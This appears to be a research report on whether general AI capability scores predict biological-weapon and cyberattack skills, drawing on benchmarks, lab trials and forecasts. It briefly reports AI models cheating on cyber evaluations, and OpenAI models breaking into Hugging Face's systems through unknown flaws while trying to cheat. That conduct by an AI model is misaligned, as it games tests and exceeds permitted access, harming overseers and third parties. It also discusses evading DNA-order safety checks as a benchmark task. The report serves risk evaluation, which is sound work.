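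The evidence on transfer is less varied than the number of papers suggests. Separate studies by Huan, Bai and Cheng and their colleagues all used Qwen models, as did *REASONING GYM*, and *Where and What to Reward?* mostly used them too. Cheng and colleagues note that even random or wrong rewards can improve Qwen's reasoning, but work much less well in other model families. If Qwen's pre-training included an unusually large amount of mathematics, that could explain why all five studies found that mathematics improves easily.

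## Do general scores predict skills relevant to biological weapons?

Among released models, general scores predict results on written biology exams fairly well when the models differ greatly in strength, but less reliably when they are similar. Researchers also test biological skill with laboratory problems that a model solves on a computer, and with trials in which novices work in a real laboratory. Nobody has measured how well general scores predict what people achieve in a laboratory with a model's help. A developer can also change how much biology a model knows, by adding or leaving out training text, while hardly changing its general scores.

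### Factual knowledge

WMDP (2024) is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive facts. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' WMDP results with a general score, the first principal component of their results on ordinary benchmarks. Models with higher general scores usually did better on WMDP.

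That result is now mainly of historical interest. The models ranged from weak to strong, which inflates any correlation. WMDP also tests much the same thing as other science exams, and in the four-dimensional version of the ECI it falls on the dimension for scientific knowledge. The relationship also depends on models being trained on ordinary data, since filtering the training data in *Deep Ignorance* lowered WMDP-Bio scores with almost no effect on general ones.

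Newer exams test much rarer knowledge. World Class Bio has 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, and graders mark the written answers against a list of required points. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, gave the exam to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 53.2%, behind three older OpenAI models: GPT-5.2 (56.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%). But GPT-5.5 also had the highest score SecureBio had recorded on a test of practical virology, so a newer model can lead on one biology test while trailing older models on another.

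Refusals complicate the comparison because the three older models each refused about 16% of the questions and were scored only on the rest. GPT-5.4's overall result would fall to 53.2% if it scored about 32% on the questions it refused, which is possible if those were the hardest ones. The test also has only 96 questions, so a gap of four points equals the marks for about four questions.

### Laboratory troubleshooting

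The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory practice. Its 322 questions focus on what to do when an experiment goes wrong, and some include images. A model has to select every correct answer from a list.

Expert virologists average 21.6% on the test. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). GPT-5.5 outscored all of them with 52%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Astra scored about the same on a revised version whose answers are harder to guess without knowing the virology, so shortcuts in the original questions probably don't explain its high score.

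These three models rank in the same order on the VCT as by release date, so we would expect any general score that rises over time to predict that order. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra is more informative, because the same developer released them fairly close together. SecureBio gave both models four of its knowledge tests.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 score | Change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
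|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 52.0% | Up about 3 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with especially worrying viruses | 64.7% | Up modestly |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | Down |
| World Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | Down |

The newer model's ECI is about five points higher, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate. If biological skill always rose with general capability, all four scores should have risen. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct jump in biological ability.

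This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the differences are small. Three points on the VCT is about ten questions, and the five-point gap in ECI is no larger than the index's usual uncertainty. Still, someone who knew only that GPT-6.2 Astra was stronger in general would have predicted the wrong direction of change on two of the four tests, and a safety team should expect errors of this kind.

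Safeguards can also create a misleading gap between a model's general score and its virology score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions about worrying viruses but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If testers counted refusals as wrong answers, it would look far worse at virology than its general score implies, although anyone who got past the safeguards might still be able to get the knowledge from it. SecureBio therefore asks developers for versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards turned off.

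### Laboratory work on a computer

Answering questions about an experiment is easier than planning one and writing the software to run it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks of the harder kind, with programming tools and in some cases web search. Paid biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming also did the tasks without AI, for up to five hours each and 175 hours in total.

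| Task | Number of experts | Average expert score (out of 1) | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that fit together | 12 | 0.33 | Strong, with one perfect score |
| Program a robot that handles liquids | 9 | 0.20 | Strong, with two perfect scores |
| Get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks | 13 | 0.22 | Weakest of the three |

Each model outscored the median expert on the tasks it attempted. The experts made programming mistakes as well as biological ones, so the comparison partly reflects how much better the models are at writing code. A general score that includes coding tests would probably predict results on the robot task well, at least until models reach the top of the scale.

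Liu and colleagues think the models were weaker at evading the safety checks because nobody has published a method for it. If they're right, general scores that mostly reward applying known methods may not predict this skill well. But the results leave out Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which refused the task every time, and two of these had perfect scores elsewhere. On a later version of the task, with safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% and GPT-6 Astra 72.8%, again the reverse of their order on the ECI.

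Computer tests can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model had done worse in simulation, probably because it often didn't check its work there. In the laboratory, an assistant showed the model each error message, and it usually fixed the problem at once.

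Real experiments also produce messier evidence than most tests contain. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. A general score based on tidy problems could miss it too.

### A general index for biology

SecureBio combines biology test results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI to compare models on one scale even if they took different tests. Its public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies.

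No one seems to have published a comparison between this index and the ECI. Such a comparison would be the most direct evidence on whether general strength predicts biological skill, and most of the data needed are already public. An analyst could plot one index against the other, fit a line and see how far individual models fall from it.

The analyst couldn't subtract one index from the other, because each has its own arbitrary scale. The plain correlation would also be of little use. Cai's talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, showed that scores were rising on all the biology tests SecureBio was tracking. The ECI has risen too, so the two indexes would almost certainly be strongly correlated across three years of models. The useful figure for a decision about the next model is the typical residual among models released within a few months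 of one another.

An unusually high or low biology score could still have more than one explanation. SecureBio modelled two of its other tests on the VCT, so all three share a format. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format tend to rank models similarly, so an index built largely from these tests would partly measure how well models handle that format. The index would also average out opposite changes in different skills, like those between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though a particular threat might depend on only one of those skills.

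### Novices with and without AI

A skilled model is most worrying if it makes unskilled people more capable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly on computer-based tasks, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, but accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. AI helped on every benchmark except one that asked for long answers about virology, where the two groups did about equally well.

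The results in a real laboratory were much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

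The participants attempted five tasks related to making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed this. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success far less likely or more than twice as likely.

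*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

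The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

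Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation of the data, but no benefit is still plausible.

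Most experts had expected higher completion rates. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

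However, the trial can't show how uplift depends on a model's general score, because everyone in the AI group used models of roughly the same generation. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The best models now score about 24 points higher on the ECI, well outside the range the trial covered. To estimate how uplift changes with general score, researchers would have to give some novices weaker models and others stronger ones, or repeat the trial with newer models.

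### Missing skill or bad advice?

The models in the trial did very well on biology tests, but the laboratory results were weak. One possible reason is that the novices lacked practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they are healthy. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

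Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice, or that the novices couldn't get good advice out of them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which a model can do on a computer.

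The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right materials and a workable method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work was as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than the 21% implied by 12 out of 56.

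By a rough estimate, better advice could have doubled the group's success rate. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. Even so, it implies that more than half of those with a workable plan would have failed.

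The reanalysis also doesn't show how much worse the AI advice was than information found by searching the internet, because these counts cover only the AI group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices' practical skills stayed the same.

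People can fail to benefit from a capable model even when the task requires no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), AI models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, even though they only had to describe the problem and use the answer. A similar loss could explain part of the laboratory result. People may also get better at using AI with practice.

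Biologists also disagree about how much of a barrier practical skill is. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people often treat very different skills as one obstacle. By their estimate, a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the internet group learned to grow cells, more than its organisers expected. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so being able to learn individual techniques doesn't mean being able to carry out the whole sequence.

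General scores might track uplift reasonably well if bad advice was the main obstacle, because uplift should then grow as models improve. If the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, scores could keep rising with little change in how novices perform in the laboratory. The reanalysis suggests that both mattered in 2025. Models have since improved much more than novices' practical skills, so lack of skill probably accounts for more of the remaining difficulty.

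Only new trials can settle this, and they are slow. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four leading models came out while it was running. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still give an accurate impression.

### Specialised design tools

Some AI systems with biological skills have no general score. A model that predicts protein structures or designs new molecules doesn't answer questions in ordinary language, so it can't take the tests used to calculate the ECI.

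Epoch AI counted 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024, about half of them for designing proteins or small molecules. Only 2.3% had documented tests for dangerous abilities, and about two thirds of those were leading language models. Of the more than 1,100 other models, roughly nine had documented tests. Many of the untested tools may pose little danger, but their developers can't use a general language score to show it.

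The amount of computation used in training is a poor predictor of skills relevant to biological weapons. The largest training runs for biology models used about a hundredth as much computation as those for leading language models, and Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of data. A small model trained on unusually good data could therefore be very capable in one area.

Larger, more general biology models don't always perform better either. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a comparison in which specialised models predicted gene activity better than general-purpose DNA models. GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI released in April 2026, beat GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a set of biology tests. Its largest gains were in choosing materials for assembling DNA. Because the gains were uneven, testers can't tell which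 biological skills have improved just from knowing that a model specialises in biology.

General models can also use specialised tools, or even rebuild them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio tested whether models can rebuild biological AI tools, because some developers withhold parts of their tools to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces the test, in which an AI agent has to recreate a tool from limited published information. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, and in some cases its copy did better than the published tool. A language model that can't predict how a protein will behave may still be able to build a program that can, so its coding ability can matter as much as its knowledge of biology.

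## Do general scores predict skill at cyberattack?

Coding ability matters even more for cyberattack than for rebuilding biological tools. General scores depend partly on coding tests, so we might expect them to predict cyber skill better than biological skill. Researchers can also run cyber tests entirely on computers, which gives them more results to compare. One group published a forecast based on a general rating, and enough time has passed to check it.

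### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how well the best models would do in January 2026 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. In each task, the model attacks a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The forecast had two steps. The first fitted a straight line to the general ratings of models that were leading when they came out, and extended that line to a future date. The ratings came from public votes on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The second step converted the predicted rating into a Cybench score, using an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top rating rises from 1,300 to 1,400 in a year, and that the curve converts 1,300 to a score of 32% and 1,400 to 68%. The forecast for the end of that year would be 68%.

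Pimpale and colleagues first tried several versions of the method on 38 older models and six general benchmarks. They fitted each version to the earlier models and predicted the scores of the best later ones. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| General measure used as the middle step | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
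| Rating from public votes | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component of other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasts that started from release date were more accurate when they used a general measure as an intermediate step. The principal component did slightly better than the public ratings, but the researchers chose the ratings because almost every leading model had one.

They also tested the second step alone, which is closer to the situation of a developer that has already measured a model's general strength. The typical error was 8.0 points with the public ratings and 6.8 with the principal component. But none of the six benchmarks was about cybersecurity, and some test periods were only two months long, whereas the Cybench forecast looked eleven months ahead.

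The forecast for January 2026 was 55% for models with simple tools and 66% for models with the best publicly known setups. By then, a model with simple tools had reached 55%, but the 66% forecast was far too low.

| Setup | Forecast for January 2026 | Score by then |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55% | 55% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) |
| Best known | 66% | 89% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |

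The first score comes from TakeoverBench, a website that tracks benchmark results. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, had scored only 38%. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) gives Anthropic's original figure for Opus 4.5, about 82%. Anthropic later found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong, and the web page *Cybench* lists the revised figure of 89%. For technical reasons, Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks. If Opus 4.5 had failed the other five, it would still have scored about 78% on all 40.

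Pimpale and colleagues expected the best setups to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic used from the full set of 40. Even if it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, so it either reached 90% before the interval began or came within 2.5 percentage points.

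The error could have come from either step. In the invented example, if the top rating had risen to 1,440 instead of 1,400, the same curve would give 79%, so the forecast of 68% would be 11 points too low even though the curve was right. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their line mostly to models that improved through larger pre-training, and they warned that reasoning models might bring faster progress. The top ECI score did rise much faster after reasoning models arrived, so the first step probably caused some of the error, but we can't tell from the Cybench results how much.

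### A separate index for cyber skill

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested whether Mythos was as unusual as Anthropic claimed. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, which works much like the general index. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general collection, estimates the difficulty of all the benchmarks jointly, and then calculates each model's cyber score from the cyber results alone.

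The general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so comparing it with the Cyber ECI is a fairer test of prediction than comparing it with the mathematics or software scores, which come from benchmarks the general ECI already includes.

Epoch AI rescales the Cyber ECI, like its other subject scores, to match the pace of the general index, so the cyber scores can't show whether cyber skill has grown faster than general ability over several years. They can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a change in which one developer's models go from scoring lower on cyber than on the general index to scoring higher.

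Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April 2026, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

Some analysts doubted that there was much of a jump. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the model's score on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of cyber defence, was almost exactly on trend. On CyberGym, where models have to reproduce known flaws in real software, the model scored only slightly higher than a publicly available GPT model.

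Epoch AI's explanation is that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier one, which produced the CTI-REALM score, was about as good as GPT-5.5. Scores on several of the older tests were also close to the maximum, so those tests couldn't show how far ahead the later version was. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about leading models, because both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%.

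This explanation is convincing for skill at attack, where newer and harder tests show a large gap. It leaves the question of defence open, because CTI-REALM is the only benchmark in Epoch AI's original collection that is explicitly about defence. Most of the others measure how well a model can exploit flaws, so the Cyber ECI mainly measures that skill.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a piece of software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to do something unauthorised. The evidence for a jump is much stronger for developing exploits than for finding flaws.

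Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested whether models could exploit known flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic reports that almost all the successes in its formal version of the test relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes should not be counted as separate achievements. But Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

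A jump like this could come partly from all-or-nothing scoring, because an exploit works only if the model gets several steps right. ExploitBench instead gives partial credit, with 16 levels of progress on each of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview's score jumped there too. Anthropic reports that every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards exploiting them, so the first part of the task no longer distinguished between models.

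Epoch AI found no equally good test of finding flaws, so it looked at how many flaws 21 major organisations had disclosed. According to Epoch AI's later figures, those organisations published about 2,500 high- or critical-severity flaws in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The increase may be partly because people were searching much harder. Project Glasswing alone offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

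The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. That could mean older models were already good at the task, as Epoch AI concludes, or that curl had been checked so thoroughly that few flaws were left to find.

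Users reported that Mythos Preview saved them time on false alarms because it was good at writing exploits and could use them to check whether a suspected flaw was real. One cyber skill, such as writing exploits, can therefore make another, such as finding flaws, more useful without directly improving it.

### Did general ability jump too?

If Mythos Preview's general score rose as sharply as its cyber score, a developer could have expected the cyber jump after running general tests. Otherwise, the developer would have had little warning from the general score.

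Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, mostly from internal benchmarks. By this measure, improvement sped up in the period leading to Mythos Preview, to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the previous rate, depending on which earlier model is used to mark the change.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the rates behind the larger ratio, 15.7 points a year before Opus 4.6 and 67.4 after. It also reads approximate scores from Anthropic's graph, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, which came out two months later. At the earlier rate, gaining eight points would take about six months, so Mythos Preview was around four months ahead of Anthropic's general trend. The later rate implies a gain of about 11 points in those two months, which would put Mythos Preview between six and seven months ahead.

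Those figures are close to the seven months in the Cyber ECI, so general improvement could explain more than half of the cyber jump, and perhaps nearly all of it. But the figures depend on very few models. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, and it warns that choosing other reasonable benchmarks could raise or lower the model's score.

The two trends also cover different models, since Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Epoch AI's cyber trend includes other companies' models. *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by technology writer Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. He found that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, without an acceleration across the industry. If he is right, someone using the industry's general trend would have expected a much smaller cyber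 jump. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful, and at least one older score in Naam's graph doesn't match the public figure.

On either view, extending the earlier trends to April 2026 would not have predicted the jump. But if Anthropic's index is roughly right, a developer that had measured the finished model's general strength should have expected a large gain in cyber skill. This would resemble a failure in the first step of Pimpale and colleagues' method, with the second step working much better.

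Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview's hacking skill supports a close link between general ability and skill at cyberattack. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit software flaws in this way. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic credits those improvements to human research but has not published the details, so outsiders can't check how closely the training resembled cyber work.

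Even if the account is correct, it doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding code, so training on ordinary programming could improve both programming and hacking simply because the two overlap. Claude models have usually been better at software engineering than their general scores would predict, so a software score might predict cyber skill better than the general ECI does.

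### How fast are cyber time horizons growing?

Time horizons, unlike the Cyber ECI, can show whether cyber skill grows faster than other skills. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, using cyber tasks that each test one or a few skills. Experts have done over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI uses experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

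| Date of AISI's estimate | Finding |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Time horizon doubling every 8 months |
| February 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far above both trends |
| July 2026 | Trend over the past year about 60% steeper with a larger computing budget |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public figure for the doubling time, eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the faster estimate and the two models that exceeded it. AISI did not say whether those models were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

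Other groups found similar rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* estimated a doubling time of about five months, although it relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks take humans. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

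AISI calculated from METR's results that time horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold a year. Its estimate for cyber tasks was a doubling every 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. The difference may not be real, because the cyber estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out. Until the jump in April 2026, cyber and software skills therefore seem to have grown at roughly the same rate, as we would expect if they scaled together.

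AISI's narrow tasks were too easy to measure that jump precisely. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and undetected cheating could make scores too high.

AISI therefore also uses simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack without help. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, in three of ten attempts. The version AISI tested earlier could not complete it, so a model's cyber skill can change noticeably between versions with the same name.

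The computing budget made an even larger difference. AISI had limited each attempt at a narrow task to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable over time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million increased the time horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that sevenfold increase (2.8 doublings) would take about 13 months, which is longer than Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the cyber trend.

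Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Suppose a developer tests older models with small token budgets and fits a curve that predicts cyber skill from general scores. Even if the curve correctly predicts a new model's small-budget score, it could underestimate what the model would do for an attacker willing to spend more.

Average scores can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of the tasks in its various test sets.

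### The models of late 2026

Progress since Mythos Preview seems to have been less sudden. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, scored zero.

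In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws. This is stronger evidence of practical skill than a high score on a simulated attack, since AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

Safeguards have made it harder to compare general and cyber scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing some cyber and biology tasks. The two forms could have similar general scores but very different cyber scores, depending on how often Fable refused.

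Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) show in *CyberDualEval* how much refusals can affect scores. They gave ten models 430 flawed programs and asked them, in separate requests, to analyse the flaw, demonstrate it and exploit it. Seven of the models were closed, meaning people could use them only through their developers' services. Five of these refused every request the researchers classed as risky and 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused and had the highest success rates on both kinds of request. As with the virology tests, counting refusals as failures could make some of the closed models look less skilled than they are.

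Some cyber tests no longer separate the leading models well, even when the models rarely refuse the tasks. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch flaws. On 5 November, a model called Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.5%, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for harder work.

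Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 75.2% on the same test, about five points below the leader. But in July, AISI and its US counterpart found it far behind leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that the gap may be due to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

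AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar difference in DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on narrow cyber tasks, but it made less progress in the 32-step simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular cyber skill or couldn't keep to a long plan. Trouble with long plans would probably also lower its scores on general tests that require many steps, but a missing cyber skill might not affect its general scores.

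## How accurate must a general score be to replace a direct test?

A developer might want to use a new model's general score to skip an expensive virology test. The risk of letting a dangerous model through depends on both how closely the two scores correlate and how far below the danger threshold the general score places the model, so the correlation alone isn't enough to estimate that risk.

### From a correlation to a missed model

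To estimate the risk, we express both scores as standard deviations above or below average and assume they are normally distributed. If their correlation is r, the best prediction of a model's virology score is r times its general score, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). For r = 0.90, that is √0.19, or about 0.44.

If a model's predicted score is one standard deviation below the threshold, the model is over the threshold only if its residual is larger than 1, which is 2.3 times the residual standard deviation of 0.44. This happens about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.68, the residual standard deviation is 0.73, and the chance is about 9%.

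| Correlation | Chance of being over the threshold if predicted 0.5 below | If predicted 1 below | Distance below needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.07% | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 13% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.68 | 25% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 0.48 | 28% | 13% | 2.0 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real models. Of the last three correlations, 0.90 is Epoch AI's median between benchmarks and the ECI, 0.68 is its median between benchmarks in different categories, and 0.48 is Kearns's average after allowing for model size.

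The accuracy required depends on how much a mistake would cost. If a direct test costs $100,000 and would prevent a $10 million loss whenever the model is dangerous, it is worth running when the chance of danger is above 1%. With a correlation of 0.90, the developer could skip the test for models predicted to be at least one standard deviation below the threshold. If the loss would be $1 billion, the test is worth running when the chance of danger is above 0.01%, so the developer could skip it only for models predicted to be at least 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold. With a correlation of 0.68 and the same $1 billion loss, that distance rises to 2.7 standard deviations.

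Small risks also add up. If developers skipped the test for 20 models, each predicted to be one standard deviation below the threshold, the chance of missing at least one dangerous model would be about 20% with a correlation of 0.90 and 84% with 0.68. (This assumes that the residuals are independent.)

Assuming a bell curve may make models far below the threshold look safer than they are. With a correlation of 0.90, a model two standard deviations below the threshold has only a 0.0002% chance of being dangerous under a bell curve. Under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same spread, which produces more extreme values, the chance is about 0.2%, roughly a thousand times as high. Large residuals may not be as rare as a bell curve implies, since Mythos Preview's cyber skill may have been one.

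Noise in the virology test, by contrast, makes the estimated risk too high, because part of each residual is chance rather than skill. But if noise made up a tenth of the variance in the test scores, correcting for it would lower the estimate only from 9% to about 8%.

A developer might also want a single score to replace both a virology test and a cyberattack test. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) prove that if two scores correlate at ρ, no weighted sum of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. The same limit applies to any other single number. A general score can therefore correlate at 0.90 with both virology and cyber skill only if those two skills correlate at 0.62 or more with each other.

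### Comparing similar models

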